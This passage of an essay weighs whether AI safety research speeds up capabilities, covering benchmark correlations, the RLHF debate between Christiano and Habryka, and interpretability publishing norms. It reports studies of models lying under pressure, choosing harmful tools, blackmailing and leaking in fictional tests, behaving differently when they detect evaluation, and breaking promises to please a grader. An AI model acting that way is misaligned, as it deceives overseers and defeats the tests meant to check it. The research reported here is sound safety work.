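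Even a correlation without this problem would describe differences between models, whereas the measurement step concerns what one method does to one model. Ren and colleagues, for example, call the Brier score highly misleading for comparing models, but accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers try different techniques on the same model. A team could improve calibration, leave accuracy alone and get a better Brier score, despite the 95.5% correlation. Another team could raise its model's score on a bias test that doesn't correlate with capability by teaching the model to reason more carefully about everything, which would also add a lot of capability. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing scores from before and after each change, but not by looking at the benchmarks' correlations.

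Ren and colleagues thought that requiring researchers to hold the model fixed was too weak a rule. Early work on corrupted images used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work drifted towards measures that did not. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, which would make it harder for companies to advertise capability as safety.

A rank correlation also doesn't show how much safety scores change with capability. A team needs to know this to adjust a method's safety gain for the trend among ordinary models. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, for example, have a moderate negative correlation with capability but hardly differed between models.

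### Studies of newer models

The strongest models in the main analysis were open ones such as Llama 3 70B, which are far less capable than today's best models. Later studies have mostly tested how models behave, and they generally find that more capable models are not reliably safer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, measures honesty separately from accuracy. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the world and honest if its statements match its beliefs. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many frontier models lied under pressure. Simple interventions on a model's internal states improved honesty. These results are fairly direct evidence that researchers can split a mixed goal like truthfulness and measure the part that does not improve with capability.

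*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would choose harmful tools under pressure. In each of 5,874 simulated tasks, an agent could reach the same goal with a safe tool or a harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors while the agent faced pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of money. Because both tools would do the job, the choice depended little on skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time. OpenAI's o3 was also among the leading models of the time, but it had the lowest rate of the models highlighted in the paper. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely separate from the tendency to choose the harmful tool.

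In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) checked current methods more thoroughly by running up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through several tests of AI agents. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Capability scores correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but at only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse.

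When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the correlation moved to −0.16 for blackmail and leaks across 40 models, and to 0.34 for jailbreaks across 41. The uncertainty is large enough that both relationships may be unchanged. Among models from the same developer, the correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, averaging −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Some models with high capability scores blackmailed or leaked in nearly every decision, and others never did. This suggests that safety depends heavily on how developers train their models, though a comparison of released models can't prove it.

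The study also shows that such correlations can easily mislead. Across their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, but eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so they had fewer than 26 independent cases.

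The choice of metric also affected whether R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, appeared to track capability. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy across the two labels, but only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe records alone, so a team could honestly report either conclusion. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's headline metric.

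*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, includes models from this year. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 points higher on safety. The benchmark's own capability score is narrower than Ren and colleagues' measure, but the pattern matches the other studies of behaviour.

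### Models that recognise a test

All of these results assume that models behave in a test as they would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best in their family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) examined the internal states of 15 open models and found that recognition of tests increases predictably with model size.

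Models' ability to recognise tests could create a false link between safety and capability. Suppose two models refuse 70% of harmful requests in real use, and each refuses 15 percentage points more often when it recognises a test. If the weaker model recognises 20% of tests and the stronger one 80%, they will score 73% and 82%, even though the stronger model is no safer. Recognising a test can also make a model seem less safe than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly in a test because it can tell that its actions have no consequences.

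Researchers disagree about how much suspecting a test changes models' behavior in practice. The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* that open models mentioned a possible test in about 3–6% of runs, and refused harmful requests 3–18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even at the top of both ranges, the effect would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (6% of 18). Some of the gap may also come from the prompts, since the requests that look most like tests tend to be ones models would refuse anyway.

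However, models may react to a test without mentioning it, and they don't all react the same way. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes an experiment in which models were told in their instructions that safety researchers would review their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither mentioned the evaluation in its written reasoning. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes another experiment, in which researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

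Other work has found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evidence doesn't support a standard correction for every safety score, because the effect differs in size and direction between models.

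A method can change how often a model recognises tests, so the problem remains even when the model is held fixed. The open models OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 have the same training data, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning and mentioned being tested nearly twice as often. A team comparing their refusal rates could mistake some of the effect of this change for a gain in safety. More realistic test prompts would reduce the risk. Of five benchmarks that the OLMo researchers used, the one with the most realistic and detailed prompts drew the fewest remarks about being tested.

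## Did learning from human feedback speed up AI?

The speed step of the argument is the claim that safety results which add little measured capability do little to speed up AI. The most disputed test of this claim is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed RLHF to get AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and since 2023 researchers have argued about how much this sped up AI progress.

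### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, or reward. In a video game the reward can be points, but it is hard to write a formula that scores how well a system scrambles an egg. If a formula captures only part of what people want, the system may score highly while doing something nobody intended. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with people's judgements.

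Their system practised a task, such as playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

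exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If two behaviours have equal predicted rewards, a person has a 50% probability of preferring either one. The probability of preferring the behaviour with the higher reward is 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to fit people's choices, while the system practises to earn more predicted reward. People keep judging the system's latest behaviour because it can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model if nobody corrects them.

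The method needed little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of it was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method also worked for behaviour that people could recognise but not demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues presented the method as a step towards aligning the objectives of AI systems with human values.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward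 model learned from the rankings to score answers. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

During this practice, the reward for each answer was the reward model's score minus a penalty, β × log(*p*/*p*₀). Here *p* is the model's current probability of giving that answer, *p*₀ is the imitation-trained model's probability of giving it, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times more likely loses about 2.3β points. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

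### From a safety project to a product

Paul Christiano first wrote about learning from human feedback in 2015 and began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and then train it to act in ways they rated highly. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive for this. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it. A language-model prototype in 2017 was not good enough to scale up, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a first project on language models in 2019. Later work brought the method close to production quality, and part of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

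OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size.

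Some readers saw immediately that this was also a capability result. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from the time, recommended the work to people focused purely on capabilities because of the hundredfold reduction in parameters. The post overstated the result by describing the small and large models as performing equally well. The contractors compared answers to the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, and a person can prefer a small model's answer because it follows the instruction, even if the large model contains more knowledge.

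RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have used only the text provided (21% against 41%), and produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and was more toxic when asked to be toxic.

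These scores make InstructGPT look like a good example of improving safety more than capability, but the benchmarks missed much of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which standard tests mostly cover, made up about 18%. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire would have been a better test than the scores, because it includes a question about whether the work advances helpfulness.

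### Christiano's defence

In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, arguing that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had implemented the basic solution. Several proposals for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people use the same components as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, whose verdicts supply the reward. Christiano also thought that researchers would learn more from watching RLHF fail than from predicting its failures, and that few people would work on its speculative failures while ordinary ones remained unsolved.

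In response to the charge of speeding up AI, he argued that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially. He thought that imitation training worked nearly as well and that companies could fix obvious problems with cruder methods. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody would be more certain to develop it. He expected safety research to add only a little to AI progress in general, because safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

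There is good evidence that the idea behind RLHF was already circulating. Christiano and colleagues cite experiments on learning from human feedback going back to 2009, and describe their contribution as scaling it up to modern neural networks. But an idea can circulate for years before anyone makes it practical, so this is better evidence that someone would have developed RLHF eventually than that someone would have done so soon.

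One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have done much good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters because people can start earlier on the next problem. He was right that work can be valuable even if others would have done it later, but the same reasoning applies to harm. If his team brought RLHF forward by two years, both alignment research and commercial development gained from those two years, and anyone defending the work has to compare those gains.

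Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more suddenly. He preferred that training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers could scale up very quickly at the lower cost. He expected most useful safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous, so he valued extra time early on less than his critics did.

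This argument is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that RLHF had little commercial effect. Withholding RLHF could have caused a large jump later only if it hid a lot of capability from investors, in which case releasing it must have drawn in a lot of investment. Christiano could reply that a small delay would do little harm and little good, but then the danger of an abrupt jump does little to justify the work.

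In the discussion that followed, he gave what he considered a better argument against the impact of his work, which was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that suited smaller models. Most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they actually required.

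### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

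Habryka also doubted that others would soon have done the same. He wrote that no capability-focused laboratory except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI, had built its own system for RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was closer to two and a half years, and DeepMind used RLHF in that time to train Sparrow, a chatbot it presented in September 2022. But DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, so Sparrow is weak evidence that a laboratory with no link to the original safety work would have developed the method. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it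 would speed up AI.

The two also disagreed about how much difference one product can make. Christiano thought ChatGPT became so influential because the public had underestimated language models, and that the release of GPT-4 would probably have corrected that mistake anyway. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same investment without ChatGPT, and the $10 billion was spread evenly over a year, ChatGPT would have added only about $3 billion. Habryka could object that GPT-4 would not have had the same effect without RLHF.

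### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka and Christiano both put numbers on their disagreement, all of them guesses. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. He thought that investment could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of that variation. The variation explained by products would then be a quarter of total investment, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that.

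Christiano objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more investment than existed. He later noted that many causes can each have a large effect while total investment varies only modestly, because independent causes partly cancel out. For example, a hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion. He also accepted that if total investment was as large as Habryka said, ChatGPT might have raised it by $10 billion, or 2–5%.

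Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in investment lasting one year would bring AI forward by less than a week. If progress were proportional to investment, the figure would be about one to two and a half weeks, so his guess makes sense if each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. He guessed one to two weeks if the increase continued after the first year, and one to four weeks for the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT.

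Habryka thought that the extra money would go towards general AI more directly than most AI spending does, and guessed that each dollar would count three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by this factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and estimated a speedup of eight to sixteen weeks.

| Question | Christiano's guess | Habryka's guess |
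|---|---|---|
| How much investment did ChatGPT add? | Possibly $10 billion, on a broad definition of AI investment | About $10 billion, which he later raised by half |
| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF? | Little, because imitation would have worked almost as well | At least half |
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Doubtful |

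Taking half of Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks as RLHF's share gives at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period. For example, 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, which fits his estimate that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are of different things, since the first is of a method's effect through a famous product and the second is of one person's contribution to progress over four years.

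The total investment figure affects the estimate less than Habryka's multiplier of three to five and his allowance for a worse race, and he had no data for either. Another commenter doubted that the large companies could spend so much so quickly, and guessed that they would invest a combined $50 billion or so. With Habryka's $100 billion for newer companies, the total would be $150 billion, and $10 billion would be nearly 7% of it instead of 2–5%. Any of these estimates could shrink almost to nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway.

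Christiano thought a speedup of a week did no major harm, partly because few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week of their work mattered little. This defence is weaker for a method published today, since far more people now work on AI safety. It also depends on how strong the general case for delaying AI is.

### What did RLHF itself add?

A comparison of two OpenAI models comes close to testing this question. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation, including of outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the original training data, so even this modest improvement could have another cause.

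The comparison would also show only what reinforcement learning added to human feedback, leaving out what human feedback added to GPT-3, because both models learned from human ratings. Some people use "RLHF" for both kinds of training. If safety researchers get the credit or blame for training on human ratings in general, the comparison misses part of their effect, because text-davinci-002 was already trained that way.

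The InstructGPT experiments offer better evidence because the researchers controlled the training. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors liked answers from the models trained with reinforcement learning most, followed by the imitation-trained model, GPT-3 with a good prompt, and GPT-3 alone. They preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning, to the large imitation-trained model about 73% of the time. I would expect a lower figure if reinforcement learning had no practical advantage over imitation, but the experiments measured contractors' preferences, not how many customers would have paid for the weaker model.

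ChatGPT differed from earlier models in other ways too. It was free, anyone could use it without programming, and OpenAI had trained it for conversation. Its underlying model was stronger than the original GPT-3, and it seemed to keep track of longer conversations. Christiano thought these differences mattered more than RLHF, and that imitation training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. One user who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation disagreed about the interface, because they found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to UBS analysts, but this figure doesn't show how much of its popularity was due to RLHF rather than to a free and convenient website.

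Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, as a possible comparison. Sydney became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed that the next best method produced a commercially unviable product. Others suspected that Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier imitation-trained models did not. Sydney could also read search results, and some users planted text online to provoke it.

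Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF because the central claim about its training was a guess. But it suggests why average scores could understate RLHF's commercial value. A large company may care more about avoiding rare, embarrassing answers, especially ones that users try to provoke, than about making answers slightly better. If RLHF mainly prevents bad answers, it could help a company release a product even if it does little to improve the model's average performance.

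The evidence supports a position between the two men's. RLHF improved on imitation in a controlled comparison, so Christiano probably understated its practical value, but no evidence shows that it caused at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Even Christiano accepts that his work sped up AI a little. RLHF is a counterexample to the speed step as a general rule, because it lowered several capability scores but still made AI more useful and more attractive to investors. The speedup could have been anywhere from a few days to a few months.

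### Reinforcement learning after ChatGPT

Neither man's estimate included what reinforcement learning later did for language models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) attributes recent advances in reasoning models primarily to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the result, for example by running tests on a model's code, so nobody has to rate the answer. RLHF may have sped up the development of RLVR, because OpenAI's safety team had to build a lot of infrastructure for reinforcement learning on language models. But RLVR needs no model of human preferences, and researchers who wanted better coding models had an obvious reason to try it. The later success of reinforcement learning therefore raises the possible speedup from RLHF, but it doesn't show how much RLHF caused.

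It also weakens the claim that imitation works nearly as well, at least for today's models. People can demonstrate a polite answer, but not a solution to a problem they cannot solve. However, Koller proves that RLVR can push a model's written reasoning arbitrarily far from normal language, while imitation training does not, and that limiting this drift also limits the reward the model can expect to earn. The drift is a safety problem because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning may understand less of it.

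Another drawback is that a model may learn to please its grader, the process that scores its answers, instead of doing what its developers want. The two are hard to tell apart because a good grader usually rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

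Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding task. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

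Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so the most striking change was how honest it became after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This somewhat supports an objection that Christiano rejected in 2023, that training on ratings can cover up problems. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to score well, then behave differently when it expects something else to score well.

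Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task about falsifying reports. They had first measured choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, which have no correct answer and come up in many coding tasks. Averaged over 14 style evaluations, the late version followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little. The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main evaluations. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

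The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence that RLVR doesn't inevitably lead to grader-pleasing.

Researchers are starting to work out when reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour grows in each round of training in proportion to π × *A*, where π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour and *A* is how much better than average those attempts score. If two behaviours have the same *A*, one that appears in 10% of attempts initially grows ten times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A related equation, with one constant fitted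 to a single run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well (a correlation of 0.79). Changes to the reward also reduced misbehaviour about as much as the equations predicted, so developers may be able to use the equations to prevent problems.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every task, while a trick that works in one coding exercise is useless elsewhere. If this is right, developers cannot rely on broader training alone to remove reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

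These studies partly support Christiano's belief that researchers learn more about alignment failures once they can observe them in trained systems. But the o3 experiments concern capabilities-focused training, which developers would have had reasons to do without RLHF. The experiments are therefore better evidence for studying reinforcement learning now than for having developed RLHF early.

Reinforcement learning can also make models behave better when the reward targets good behaviour directly. OpenAI researchers trained a model in realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and it scored better on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including improvements in areas the training didn't cover. They found much weaker gains on other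 models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

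## Does publishing research on how models work help others build stronger ones?

RLHF is a training method, so developers could apply it directly to their models. Many interpretability papers only explain how a neural network computes its outputs, without changing the network. According to the speed step, such a paper should do almost nothing to speed up AI. But a reader may learn from the explanation how to build a better network.

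### From induction heads to H3

The best-known example began with a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers on induction heads. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier parts of a text. An induction head is a small part of this mechanism that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a story has introduced "Inspector Okafor", an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Inspector". The researchers argued that these heads explain much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

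Attention needs a lot of computing for long texts because the amount grows in proportion to *n*², where *n* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). State space models keep a running summary of the text instead, and their computing needs grow in proportion to *n* log *n*. When a text grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much computing, while a state space model needs about 167 times as much. In 2022, however, state space models were worse than transformers at language.

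Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used the work on induction heads to find out why state space models did worse than transformers on language. They gave state space models small artificial tasks that an induction head would solve easily, such as recalling which symbol had followed a given symbol earlier in a sequence. The models did badly because they had trouble remembering particular tokens and comparing them. The team then designed a layer, H3, with components to help with both. In December 2022, they reported that H3 solved the artificial tasks and came close to transformers on ordinary text. Hybrid models that kept two attention layers did slightly better than transformers and could generate text 2.4 times as fast.

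The Anthropic paper had identified a small skill that good language models have, but had not proposed a new design. Knowing about this skill let Fu and colleagues test an idea on a tiny model in an artificial task before paying to train a large one. No one could have foreseen this use of the paper by running a capability benchmark.

How much credit Anthropic's paper deserves is less certain. H3 is named after HiPPO, an earlier method for state space models, so this line of research was well under way before anyone described induction heads. Tests of recall are older still. Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness without the paper, though perhaps later.

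### Did the improvement last?

A 2023 LessWrong post presented H3 as a real case of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan replied that authors had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that as far as he knew, none of these advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or survived when developers scaled models up. He explained this with the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat clever structures that people build into a network by hand. There are a few exceptions, including attention and the skip connections that let information bypass a layer.

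Chan's description fitted H3 at the time. Its largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had about 65 times as many, and no leading model was known to use H3. Another design, Hyena, soon built on H3 and drew on the induction heads paper, but it didn't replace the transformer either.

Later work fits his argument less well. In December 2023, Dao and Albert Gu presented Mamba, a state space model whose basic block borrows from H3's, and they too tested it on an induction-head task. Companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. This falls far short of showing that the induction heads paper led to those products, since Mamba also contains new ideas. But the line of work that Chan discussed did hold up to some extent in larger models. Nobody outside the leading American companies can say whether it reached their strongest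 models, because these companies no longer publish their designs.

Chan did not conclude that researchers should publish everything. He wrote that because few advances last, people can learn little about the overall risk from any one case, and that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect. Suppose that 99 of every 100 interpretability papers have no effect on the pace of AI and one brings powerful AI forward by 100 days. The average paper would then bring it forward by one day. Yet someone who followed up 20 papers picked at random would have an 82% chance of finding no effect, and might reasonably think that publishing was safe.

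### When should researchers publish?

Earlier in 2023, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, had set out criteria for publishing interpretability work. They thought that there is no general answer, and that the decision depends mainly on how easily a result advances alignment compared with how easily people could use it to advance capabilities. They recommended publishing widely when a result has low potential to advance capabilities, and first showing it to a few trusted people and organisations when that potential is high.

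Hobbhahn and Chan's discussion of superposition shows how two solutions to the same problem could call for different decisions. A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which makes its neurons hard to interpret. They thought a technique for separating the concepts in a trained network was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that explained the overlap in general. On their criteria, the insight would need more caution, although it would be the greater scientific achievement.

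They warned that a few publishing decisions will account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learnt little about the risk of publishing a major one. They also suspected that as interpretability becomes more useful for alignment, it becomes more useful for capabilities too. If they are right, interpretability research has done little harm so far partly because it has not been very useful for either purpose.

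A researcher who signed his reply as Lucius thought that alignment would require people to understand language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. In his view, anyone who understood models that well could probably also improve existing designs, which developers had found mostly through guesswork. He doubted that researchers could tell in advance which insights would help safety more. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that past interpretability work had done little for safety or capability because the field wasn't very good yet, but he thought that if it succeeded, it would do far more good than most capability research.

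Others disagreed about who would benefit from a result that could help either safety or capability research. Some argued that so few people work on interpretability that each paper adds a lot to safety research and very little to AI research overall. Critics answered that there are far more capability researchers and their problem is easier, so they would be the first to exploit a new finding. But if capability researchers already have many ways to improve their models, one more may hardly help them, while a single workable method could make a big difference to a safety problem that has none. The answer therefore depends more on whether a finding removes an obstacle, and for whom, than on how many people read it.

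One commenter suggested choosing research with a narrower range of uses. He argued that Anthropic's exploratory work on transformers had helped inspire new architectures, while a project that studied models' values had produced a way of steering their behaviour. But exploratory work can also reveal safety problems that nobody knew to look for. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse. He thought these methods might be especially important to publish.

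### Closed research and its costs

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a stricter arrangement. He wrote that if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. They would promise not to use it to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. This would prevent cases like H3 without making each researcher work alone, but it needs the coordination that Soares said he did not have. Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, was also building more capable models.

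James Payor, who thought researchers were publishing too much, proposed more modest restrictions. Researchers could present sensitive work at invitation-only workshops or on a private website where authors approve each reader. Readers could sign an agreement not to use the work for capabilities without the authors' permission. Lucius suggested starting with promises that were not legally binding, so that researchers would be used to confidentiality before anyone made a dangerous discovery. When asked how sharing within a trusted circle would work across organisations, Payor admitted he mostly meant keeping work inside a single research group. That would leave independent researchers and small organisations with few people to show their work to.

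Secrecy would also slow safety work. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small improvements. On this view, a closed group could produce a brilliant insight but would struggle to produce a reliable tool. He would rather have capabilities arrive six months sooner, with everyone able to look inside their models fairly easily, than have the extra six months without such tools. This defence of publishing accepts that it speeds up AI but argues that the tools are worth it.

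Withholding interpretability research would also make it harder to recruit researchers. Academics need publications, and a mathematician at the University of Melbourne argued that colleagues and students who don't publish on interpretability will probably publish capability research instead. If so, part of the capability gain from their interpretability papers would have happened anyway. Nanda worried more about newcomers, whose first projects almost never affect capabilities but who can become too anxious to share them. He wanted researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone build a stronger model, and he named induction heads as an example of work that raised this concern. He thought they should worry much less about indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field or producing a fundamental insight that someone later builds on, because these were too hard to trace.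 Direct and indirect effects can be difficult to tell apart, since Fu and colleagues also built on an insight into how models work. Nanda thought the benefits of an open field were worth some gain in capabilities.

Nanda also thought that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding afterwards what to publish, because a project that would do harm if published has usually taken time from another with a clearer benefit. Casper made a similar point, arguing that risky work can leak or inspire imitators even if the researchers never publish it.

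### Interpretability in commercial models

In 2023, both sides could say that interpretability had done little for the strongest models, but that is no longer true, at least at the largest developers. Nanda now works at Google DeepMind. The interpretability team there said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical safety problems directly and checking its progress with experiments.

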